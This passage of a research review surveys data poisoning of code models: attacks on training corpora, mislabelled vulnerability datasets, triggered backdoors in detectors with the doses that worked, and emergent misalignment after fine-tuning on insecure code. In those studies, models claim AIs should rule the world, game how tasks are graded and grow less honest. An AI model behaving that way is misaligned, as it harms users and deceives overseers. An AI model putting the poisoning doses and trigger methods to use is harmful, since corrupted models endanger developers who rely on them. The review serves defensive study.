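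Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 contain at least 14 documents from the campaign's own server. The true number may be higher because the search covered only sites that people had publicly linked to the tools being studied. The server generates a different response for each request, so searching for known text would not find copies on other sites.

### Does the 250-document result support the campaign?

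The Poison Fountain campaign draws on research into small amounts of poisoned data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) traces the campaign largely to the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. Anthropic limits that study's finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

Poison Fountain is a different kind of attack because it has no trigger and its organisers want models to become worse in general. Its errors are also spread across many languages and tasks, and each competes with any correct examples in the corpus. The study therefore gives no reason to expect general damage from 250 of these files, or from a few thousand.

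Halder and colleagues' power law is more relevant because it concerns general damage, but they did not test buggy code or shares of poisoned data as small as Poison Fountain is likely to reach. In a corpus the size of The Stack v2, 250 files would make up 0.00004% of the total.

For comparison, about 17 million files in The Stack v2 contain a bug that someone later fixed. At the measured defect and pass rates, the campaign would have to upload roughly 28 million files to add as many faulty ones. The two kinds of fault are not equally harmful, since a real file may have one small bug in an otherwise useful program, while a generated file may be wrong throughout. Even so, a few thousand files would add very little to the faulty code that models already learn from.

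Later training could also correct some of the damage, because reinforcement learning discourages broken logic whenever a test exposes it.

The campaign could do more damage with a narrower target. If several hundred files contained the same misuse of an obscure programming library, they might outnumber the correct examples of its use. The fake trading service for pump.fun may have worked in much the same way. Poison Fountain's files vary, which makes them harder to trace but also less likely to repeat one mistake often enough for a model to learn it. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so its effect on models is unknown.

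## Do small flaws in curated security datasets change the models fine-tuned on them?

Small flaws that all teach the same mistake can change a fine-tuned model, but a few scattered errors probably make little difference. In one model that detects vulnerable code, about 66 poisoned functions among 21,854 were enough to create a backdoor that usually worked. There is less evidence about models trained to write safer code. The best-known experiments on them show that a few hundred good examples have a large effect, but not that a few bad ones do.

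Curated security datasets have two main uses, training models to detect vulnerable code and training models to write safer code. A detector classifies a function as vulnerable or safe, so every training example needs one of those labels. A model that writes code learns from secure programs, often paired with insecure versions of them.

### Where the examples come from

Most of these datasets start from commits that fixed security holes. Their makers treat the code before each fix as vulnerable and the code after it as secure.

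*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) describes how Big-Vul, a widely used set of C and C++ functions, was labelled. Its makers followed links from a public vulnerability database to the fixes. They labelled a function vulnerable if a fix had changed it, and labelled all the other functions in the same files safe. Devign, another popular set, came from searching commit messages for security keywords and then checking the commits by hand.

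A large dataset can contain few vulnerable examples. PrimeVul, a newer set that merges and cleans several older ones, has 224,533 functions, of which 6,062 are vulnerable, according to *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025). Fifty bad examples among the vulnerable functions would be 0.02% of the whole set but 0.8% of the vulnerable functions.

Datasets for safer coding are even smaller. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, searched more than 145 million commits for security fixes to use in a training method called SafeCoder. Keyword rules left about 150,000 candidates, and a code scanner could analyse 25,000 of those. The scanner confirmed 1,211 fixes, and cleaning and rebalancing cut these to 465. They cover 23 types of weakness, with an average of about 20 examples each, so one bad example is roughly 5%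 of the new examples of its type.

### How many labels are wrong

A commit that fixes a security flaw often changes other code too. The programmer may rename a variable, tidy a neighbouring function or adjust the code that calls the faulty part, and the labelling rule marks all of this code as vulnerable.

Croft and colleagues checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. The label was wrong for 20% in Devign, 46% in Big-Vul and 71% in D2A, which relies on warnings from an automatic code analyser. They found no errors in Juliet, a set of artificial examples written to contain known flaws. Nearly half of Big-Vul's errors arose because its makers had linked a vulnerability to the wrong commit. Most of the reports for Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, had this problem, and Chromium supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions.

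Risse and colleagues (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset and found higher error rates. Only 39 were actually vulnerable in Big-Vul, 47 in Devign and 65 in the larger DiverseVul. The error rate for Devign is therefore 53%, compared with 20% in the earlier audit. Part of the gap probably comes from the teams' different criteria. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability, and counted doubtful cases as correct, while Risse and colleagues asked whether the function itself was vulnerable.

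*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, October 2026) audited every function labelled vulnerable in three datasets. AI agents rebuilt the old version of each program, looked for an input that triggered the flaw, and ran the same input on the repaired version.

| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Confirmed | Label wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
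| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The agents agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77% of the Big-Vul functions that both had judged, the same rate at which the two human audits agreed with each other. In most of the disagreements, the agents confirmed a function as vulnerable and the human reviewers considered it safe, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

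PrimeVul's labels are much better than Big-Vul's. Newer datasets have begun to use language models to screen commits. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, CleanVul, for which a model rated each change from 0 to 4 on how likely it was to be a real security fix.

Labels on safe functions are less certain, because nobody can show that a function has no undiscovered flaws. Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in their three datasets were also labelled safe somewhere in them. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so a developer who merges them trains the model on contradictory labels.

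Researchers still use these datasets for current models. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), for example, reports fine-tuning three open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on PrimeVul, Devign and three other datasets.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

How much wrong labels harm a model depends on whether the errors are consistent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, using 45,000 Java programs. Models had to identify which of 250 programming problems each program solved. The team corrupted some of the labels either randomly, moving a program to any of the other 249 classes, or consistently, always moving programs from one class to the same wrong class.

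| Wrong labels | CodeBERT, random | CodeBERT, consistent | LSTM, random | LSTM, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.1% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| 30% | 96.9% | 91.2% | 78.7% | 68.2% |
| 40% | Not tested | 85.6% | Not tested | 56.3% |
| 50% | 96.1% | Not tested | 56.6% | Not tested |

The percentages are accuracy on correctly labelled test programs. CodeBERT is pretrained, while the LSTM is a small recurrent network trained from scratch.

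CodeBERT lost only two percentage points when half of its labels were random. This is less surprising given that the errors were spread across 249 wrong classes. Each received about 0.2% of a class's programs on average, so the correct label still outnumbered every wrong label by about 250 to 1. When 40% of a class's programs had the same wrong label, the ratio was only 3 to 2.

A vulnerability detector has only two labels, so every mislabeled vulnerable function gets the same wrong label. The columns for consistent errors are therefore the better guide, although sorting programs by problem is much easier than finding security flaws. In those columns, the damage starts small and grows faster as the error rate rises, with no obvious threshold.

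Nie and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* that label errors lowered detectors' average F1 score by up to 20.7%. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) attributes a drop of this size to a label error rate of 30%.

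Cleaning a real dataset has had smaller effects. In *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora* (2022), removing suspicious examples from Devign raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 62.9% to 63.4% at best, while removing random examples lowered it to 61.7%. The errors may have done little harm, or the method may have missed most of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that such methods detected artificial errors well but struggled with real ones.

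The same rate of label errors can also do very different amounts of damage. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) describes a model that predicts which vulnerabilities will get a working exploit. The researchers simulated training labels that missed every exploit for one type of weakness at a time. This mislabeled 14% of the training examples whether the type was cross-site scripting or memory-buffer errors, but only missing the cross-site scripting exploits substantially weakened the model.

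### Detectors learn the labelling mistakes

Detectors seem to learn real labelling errors, which are not random. Croft and colleagues trained a detector called LineVul on each dataset and tested it on held-out functions whose labels they had checked by hand. All of these functions were originally labelled vulnerable, so the detector's precision under the original labels was 100%. If it had flagged correctly and wrongly labelled functions at the same rate, correcting the labels would have lowered its precision by the share of wrong labels, which was 20%, 46% and 71% for the three real-world datasets. Precision actually fell by 29%, 50% and 80%. The detector apparently flagged wrongly labelled functions at a rate at least as high as vulnerable ones, though 70 functions per dataset is a small sample.

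The larger audit supports the same conclusion. When Zhang and Chen trained LineVul on Big-Vul's original labels, 91% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable by those labels, but only 47% were by the corrected ones. Their figures imply that for every 100 vulnerable functions LineVul caught, it also flagged about 82 that the audit had relabelled as safe. A model could do this by learning a feature the wrongly labelled functions share, such as the style of a project whose fixes the dataset's makers often misidentified.

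Retraining on corrected labels raised LineVul's F1 score on Big-Vul from 0.59 to 0.66. But when Zhang and Chen left the relabelled functions out of the test, the retrained detector scored 0.71 and the original scored 0.79. The correction had mainly taught the detector not to repeat the labelling mistake. On DiverseVul, four of five detectors still did better after retraining, even on a test without the relabelled functions. Each result comes from a single training run, and the corrected training sets also omitted the unresolved functions, so small differences may not be reliable.

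All of these experiments involve far more bad data than a typical poisoning attack. A 43% error rate can distort what a detector learns, but we can't infer from that what a 0.1% rate would do.

### Small doses of triggered poison

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested doses this small in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.3% or 0.5% of Devign's 21,854 training functions and fine-tuned CodeBERT on the result, to teach the detector to call a vulnerable function safe if it contained a trigger. The table shows how often this happened when the researchers chose the poisoned functions at random, averaged over five training runs.

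| Trigger | No poison | About 22 samples (0.1%) | About 66 samples (0.3%) | About 109 samples (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 56.7% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 92.9% |
| Varying dead code | 55.8% | 58.3% | 84.2% | 90.3% |
| Always-true check | 50.8% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 98.3% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| Rewritten number | 58.1% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 84.5% |

The first column is high because the detector missed more than half of the vulnerable functions even without poisoning. With fixed dead code as the trigger, it caught 43% of vulnerable functions without poison, 39% with about 22 poisoned samples and 10% with about 66. Its accuracy on ordinary functions stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the clean model's 63.1%, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

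For three of the five triggers, most of the rise came between 22 and 66 samples. With the renamed function, much of it had happened by 22 samples, and with the rewritten number it had barely begun at 66. The three doses are too far apart to establish a threshold, and Lee and colleagues picked them after a preliminary search for the range in which their choice of samples would matter most.

With the smallest number of poisoned functions, about 22, the success rate rose to 70.7% with fixed dead code and 73.9% with varying dead code when Lee and colleagues used their own method to select the functions. Experiments that poison random samples may therefore overestimate how many poisoned samples a careful attacker needs.

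The team's tests on another task give a better indication of how an individual model responds. They trained CodeBERT on 80,000 pairs of Java functions to recognise pairs that do the same thing, and poisoned a small number of pairs containing varying dead code:

| Poisoned pairs | Average attack success | Standard deviation across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 54.5% | 45.2 points |
| 152 | 67.0% | 43.9 points |
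| 184 | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

Five runs can average 54.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points only if most of them end close to total failure or total success. This suggests that each model switches rather abruptly, at an amount of poisoned data that depends on chance. The result is some of the best evidence for switch-like backdoors in code models, although the dataset has nothing to do with security and the unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer about 8% of the time.

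The experiments on Devign used only one training-set size, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) reports that 1% poison was often too little on small code datasets but enough on a large one. Since 1% of a small dataset is only a few samples, we would expect this result if the number matters more, as it did in general fine-tuning experiments.

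### Training models to write safer code

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, showed how much a few hundred curated examples can change a code generator's output. Their method, SVEN, used 803 pairs of insecure and repaired programs covering nine types of weakness. It trained two small add-ons, called prefixes, to make the model write either secure or insecure code, and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

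The security rate is the share of working programs in which a code scanner does not find the flaw under test. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen had a security rate of 59.1% without a prefix. The secure prefix raised it to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. Both prefixes slightly reduced the model's ability to solve ordinary programming problems. It solved 14.0% on the first attempt without a prefix, 11.7% with the secure prefix and 12.5% with the insecure prefix.

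SafeCoder came a year later and works on models that follow instructions. It combined 465 new examples with SVEN's 803 pairs, for a total of 1,268, and used 90% of them for training. It mixed these with 33,000 ordinary coding examples or 18,000 general conversations.

| Model | Without security examples | With security examples |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% | 91.2% |
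| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 89.6% |

The 465 new examples account for much of the gain. Without them, StarCoder's security rate was 74.1% instead of 92.1%, mainly because SVEN's data did not cover some of the weaknesses in the test. About 20 examples per weakness, some of them repeated during training, were apparently enough to change how a model handled that weakness.

These experiments do not test poisoning, because every security example pushes the model in the same direction. An attacker who slips 20 insecure examples into such a set has to overcome the secure ones. SVEN's prefixes were also trained only on the security pairs, as in model poisoning. SafeCoder's mixture is more realistic, but security examples still made up about one in thirteen examples in the coding mixture and one in six in the conversational one, after the team repeated examples of the rarer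 weaknesses.

One experiment with SVEN resembles natural contamination. It compared SVEN with a model trained on all 15,207 pairs of functions that had changed in their source commits, including refactoring and other edits unrelated to security. That model was worse at both writing secure code and solving programming problems, although it had 19 times as much training data. The larger set contained all 803 good pairs, but they made up only about 5% of it, so the result shows the harm from heavy contamination and not from a small dose.

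SafeCoder's training method could make some errors more harmful. Training rewards the secure version of each program and penalises the insecure one, so swapping the two versions in a pair would reward the insecure code and penalise the secure code. The penalty has an effect, since removing it lowered the security rate from 92.1% to 87.0% in StarCoder and from 90.9% to 79.0% in another model, Phi-2. The experiments by He and colleagues did not test swapped pairs.

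What a model learns about one weakness may not carry over to others. On weaknesses absent from SafeCoder's training data, the security rate rose from 49.3% to 50.4% in CodeLlama, fell from 61.4% to 57.4% in StarCoder, and rose from 57.7% to 67.4% in Mistral. SVEN's secure prefix raised the rate from 53.4% to 77.1% on four new weaknesses, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on thirteen others. Poison aimed at one weakness might therefore have a large effect on that weakness but hardly change a model's overall security rate.

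Some later datasets don't use commits. For *Secure-Instruct*, researchers had GPT-4o write the secure examples, at a total cost of $114. A set of 865 examples worked well even when GPT-4o had not first written a vulnerable version of each program. Synthetic data avoids the irrelevant changes found in real commits, and strangers can't plant examples in it directly. But if the generating model tends to write a certain insecure pattern, that pattern may appear in many examples, and scattered good examples do little to correct such a consistent error.

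Cotroneo and colleagues came closest to testing small amounts of poisoned data on code generation. Their experiment used about 690 examples and showed no clear threshold between 5 and 40 poisoned samples. The models were small and older, and it is uncertain how much a modern assistant would differ.

### An example with 1,000 samples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of secure code, 40 for each of 25 types of weakness, and 20 of the examples (2%) are bad. The estimates below are extrapolations from the experiments described so far, and nobody measured them on a set like this.

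If the 20 bad examples are spread across 20 types, each type has one bad example and 39 good ones. By the simple formula $p/(p+c)$, the model would write insecure code about 2.5% of the time for those types. Ordinary variation between training runs would probably hide an effect that small.

If all 20 concern the same weakness, they make up half of its examples, and the formula gives 50%. Cotroneo and colleagues found at most 41% with 20 poisoned samples, which were probably also about half of the relevant examples. A 41-point rise in one type of weakness would lower the average security rate over all 25 types by only 1.6 points, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss it.

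If the 20 bad examples share a rare trigger, the good examples do little to counteract them, but 20 may be too few for the model to learn the backdoor reliably. About 22 random samples had little effect on the Devign detector with four of the five triggers. If the number of samples matters, the 81 that worked for Hossen and colleagues and the 50 to 90 needed for GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that an attacker would have to poison roughly 50 to 100 of the 1,000 examples, or 5% to 10%. If the share matters instead, the 0.3% that usually worked on Devign would be three examples.

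A fairly small experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could plant 0, 3, 10, 20, 50 and 100 poisoned examples in security datasets of 1,000 and 20,000 examples, train at least ten models for each number of poisoned examples, and report the security rate for each weakness separately.

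## How much insecure code in fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour outside coding?

Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. On ordinary test questions, the effect has been clear only with thousands of insecure examples that made up most of the training set. But when researchers made the same questions look like coding tasks, some harmful answers appeared even when only 5% of the training set was insecure code.

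### The original experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment in February 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws but no warning about them. Nature Asia reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. In one exchange from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked the model for philosophical thoughts, and it answered that AIs should rule the world.

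The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Rates from later studies that reuse the eight questions are probably too high for the same reason.

Fine-tuning on insecure code did not always cause misalignment outside coding. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but had the user ask for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models showed no broad misalignment, and neither did models trained on secure code. The team explained the difference by arguing that hiding a flaw from a user suggests bad intentions, while supplying one on request does not. This is mildly reassuring about curated security datasets, which usually label vulnerable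 code as vulnerable. If such a dataset presents an insecure program as secure, that example is closer to the data that caused misalignment.

The number of unique examples mattered too. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, models trained on 500 examples showed little misalignment, while models trained on 6,000 showed a lot. All the examples were insecure in both cases, so a high share of insecure code did not make up for a small number of examples.

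### Replacing insecure answers with secure ones

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) kept the training set at 6,000 coding examples and varied how many had insecure answers. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the answers, or 4,500, were insecure. With subtly wrong health advice instead of code, 25% (1,500) was enough. The team cautions that these figures are not lower limits. They also used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues, which may have hidden weaker effects.

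The model's internal activity changed at much lower doses than its answers did. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one they called the "toxic persona" feature, which was active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them, so the feature seems to be part of the cause. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data, or 300 examples, was insecure code, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

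The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code would then make a malicious character more prominent, because this makes insecure code more probable and so lowers the training error, but that character would also behave badly in other ways. If this explanation is right, the model's tendency to act like that character may build up gradually and show in its answers only once it is fairly strong.

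Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. In their charts, bad code has no effect on moral alignment at any share, and bad financial, health or legal answers have an effect only above 75%. But the paper's discussion contradicts the charts, describing a large rise in dangerous answers at 10% to 25%. The tests also used a temperature of 0, so a model that would give a harmful answer one time in five at a higher temperature could easily have given none.

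### Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversation

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the original insecure code with harmless conversations instead of secure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, then asked the eight original questions both in ordinary chat and with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

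| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary chat | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary chat | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% or less | 22.3% | 2.1% or less | 31.2% |
| 90% | 0.4% or less | 25.0% | 2.1% or less | 43.3% |

The percentages are rates of misaligned answers, averaged over the eight questions and at least three training runs. In ordinary chat, the rates stayed this low at every share of insecure code up to 90%.

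For GPT-4o, going from 20% to 90% insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points, so most of the rise must happen below 20%. Models still gave some misaligned answers under the coding prompt at 5%, the smallest share that Dubiński and colleagues highlight. That would be 300 insecure examples if their mixtures were as large as the original dataset. They saw the same overall pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model.

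The averages hide big differences between questions. When offered a single wish at any cost, GPT-4o gave fewer misaligned answers at some higher shares of insecure code than at lower ones. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a certain share. The rises and falls are unlikely to be due to chance, because the team trained six models at each of three shares and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

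### How a coding context becomes a trigger

The bad examples in these mixtures were all code and the good ones were conversations, so the presence of code reliably indicated which kind of answer to give, even though nobody had planted a trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model behave worse both in general and specifically in contexts that resemble the training examples. Training on harmless conversations counteracts the general effect, since they show good answers in the same setting as the standard test, but it does much less to counteract the effect tied to code.

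This could explain why making 10% of the training data ordinary conversation nearly eliminated misalignment in chat, while GPT-4o remained mildly misaligned when 25% of its training examples were secure code. Secure code teaches a model how to behave when it writes programs, which the standard questions do not test. It might prevent misalignment under a coding prompt better than conversation does, because the bad examples would no longer be the only ones containing code.

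Mixing in conversation has worked less well for other kinds of bad data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases and never eliminated it. Bad advice looks like conversation, so it may be harder for a model to distinguish the two.

The trigger can be a general coding context rather than an exact phrase. Misalignment also rose when Dubiński and colleagues put the questions inside a web application template, and rose less when they only added that the user was a professional Python programmer. Even without dilution, Betley and colleagues had seen GPT-4o's misalignment rate rise from 20% to 65% in a coding context. People who use coding assistants supply such a context all the time. However, the test questions were about wishes, boredom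 and gender roles, so these rates do not measure how often an assistant would do harm during real programming work.

The same thing happens with subjects other than code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip.

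Training on insecure code that the user asked for also looks less safe under this kind of test. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question had a similar classroom framing. For GPT-4o, the rate with that framing was only 0.3%.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clean examples can confine bad behaviour to a context, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such examples can also bring it out. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 970 examples. In the bad ones, a system prompt told the assistant to care only about passing, and it gamed the way its task was graded. The clean ones were normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

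A model trained only on the bad examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the special prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% of the examples were bad, the rate was 15.7%. The trained models' rates are the highest reached during each training run, so the finished models might give fewer misaligned answers.

The likely reason is that the bad examples alone leave it unclear whether the behaviour goes with the task or with the prompt. Clean examples of the same task, without the prompt, settle the matter. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model:

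$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $L$ is the strength of the triggered behaviour, from 0 to 1, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples. The similarity between the clean and bad tasks is $q$, also from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for $a$ and 1,500 for $c$, 5,000 bad examples on their own give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. Adding clean examples of an unrelated task, for which $q$ is zero, doesn't change the strength.

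Clarke and colleagues did not use insecure code, but a developer might buy code from several contractors without knowing that one of them supplies insecure code. If that contractor's examples share a distinctive template, the secure code from the others might teach the model to misbehave whenever it sees that template. Testing that contractor's examples on their own could miss this.

### Why backdoors need less poison

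Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 4,500 answers containing insecure code made it mildly misaligned on ordinary questions. Installing a backdoor through fine-tuning took far fewer poisoned samples, 50 to 90 for one simple backdoor and about 1,000 for a harder one.

Competition with clean data is probably part of the reason. Misalignment on ordinary questions has no rare trigger, so training on any harmless answer helps to reduce it. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues further trained a misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 150 secure coding examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%.

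Training on clean data after the insecure code also seems to work better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The insecure code made up roughly 38% of the fine-tuning data, but the rate under the coding prompt was only 0.41%, compared with 22.3% for a mixture that was 20% insecure. The 0.41% rate was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

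Another difference is that a poisoned sample for a backdoor usually contains the output the attacker wants. An insecure program contains no threats or dangerous advice, so the model has to generalise from one kind of bad conduct to another. This might be why wrong health advice had an effect at a lower share of the data than insecure code did, though the OpenAI team attributes the difference to how it generated the two datasets.

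Far fewer examples can cause broad misalignment if it depends on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography. The trigger was an unusual answer format, which all 90 questions asked for. When the standard questions asked for that format, 11% of the model's answers were misaligned, but without it the model behaved normally. The 90 examples were 2.9% of the dataset, and the researchers trained the model on them for seven passes.

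Some evidence suggests that small amounts of bad data can change a model's behaviour without a trigger. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data. Adding about 100 bad examples for every 10,000 ordinary ones (1%) lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25% relative to the original model, and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 8%. The score measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true.

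The deception results are less convincing. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% (34 of 180 answers) with clean data to 22.8% (41 of 180) with 2% bad advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's rate was lower with 5% bad advice than with none.

The share of bad examples is also only a rough measure of dose, because some examples influence the model much more than others. For this reason, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that sorting training data into benign and malign is too simple.

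### Model size and training length

Many models do not become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding examples. They then compared how versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code completed 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Among the open models, only the two largest designs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three others did in one run.

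Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), but size does not fully explain susceptibility. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with only 32 billion parameters, showed one of the strongest effects in the original study.

Smaller models can also change in ways that a general misalignment test misses. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, it scored 36.8 for honesty on questions about disinformation, compared with 71.2 when they trained it on normal code. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that insecure code made models less truthful in 13 training runs but broadly misaligned in only 7.

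Misalignment appeared late in training. After 8 of its 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 examples and learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code, but it showed no detectable misalignment. Qwen3-235B reached the same point after about 1,500 examples in one run and 3,100 in the other. This fits the weak effect of 500 examples in the original study. But stopping early reduces both the number of examples and the number of updates, so the experiment cannot show which matters.

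Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early enough. If a company doesn't give customers access to intermediate versions of the model, a lower learning rate may help. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its skill at the task and showed about three-quarters less misalignment.

However, early stopping may sometimes only hide the problem. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as one trained on secure code, but the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. The 240 test sentences also contain no coding context, so a model that passes that test could still misbehave when the context involves code.
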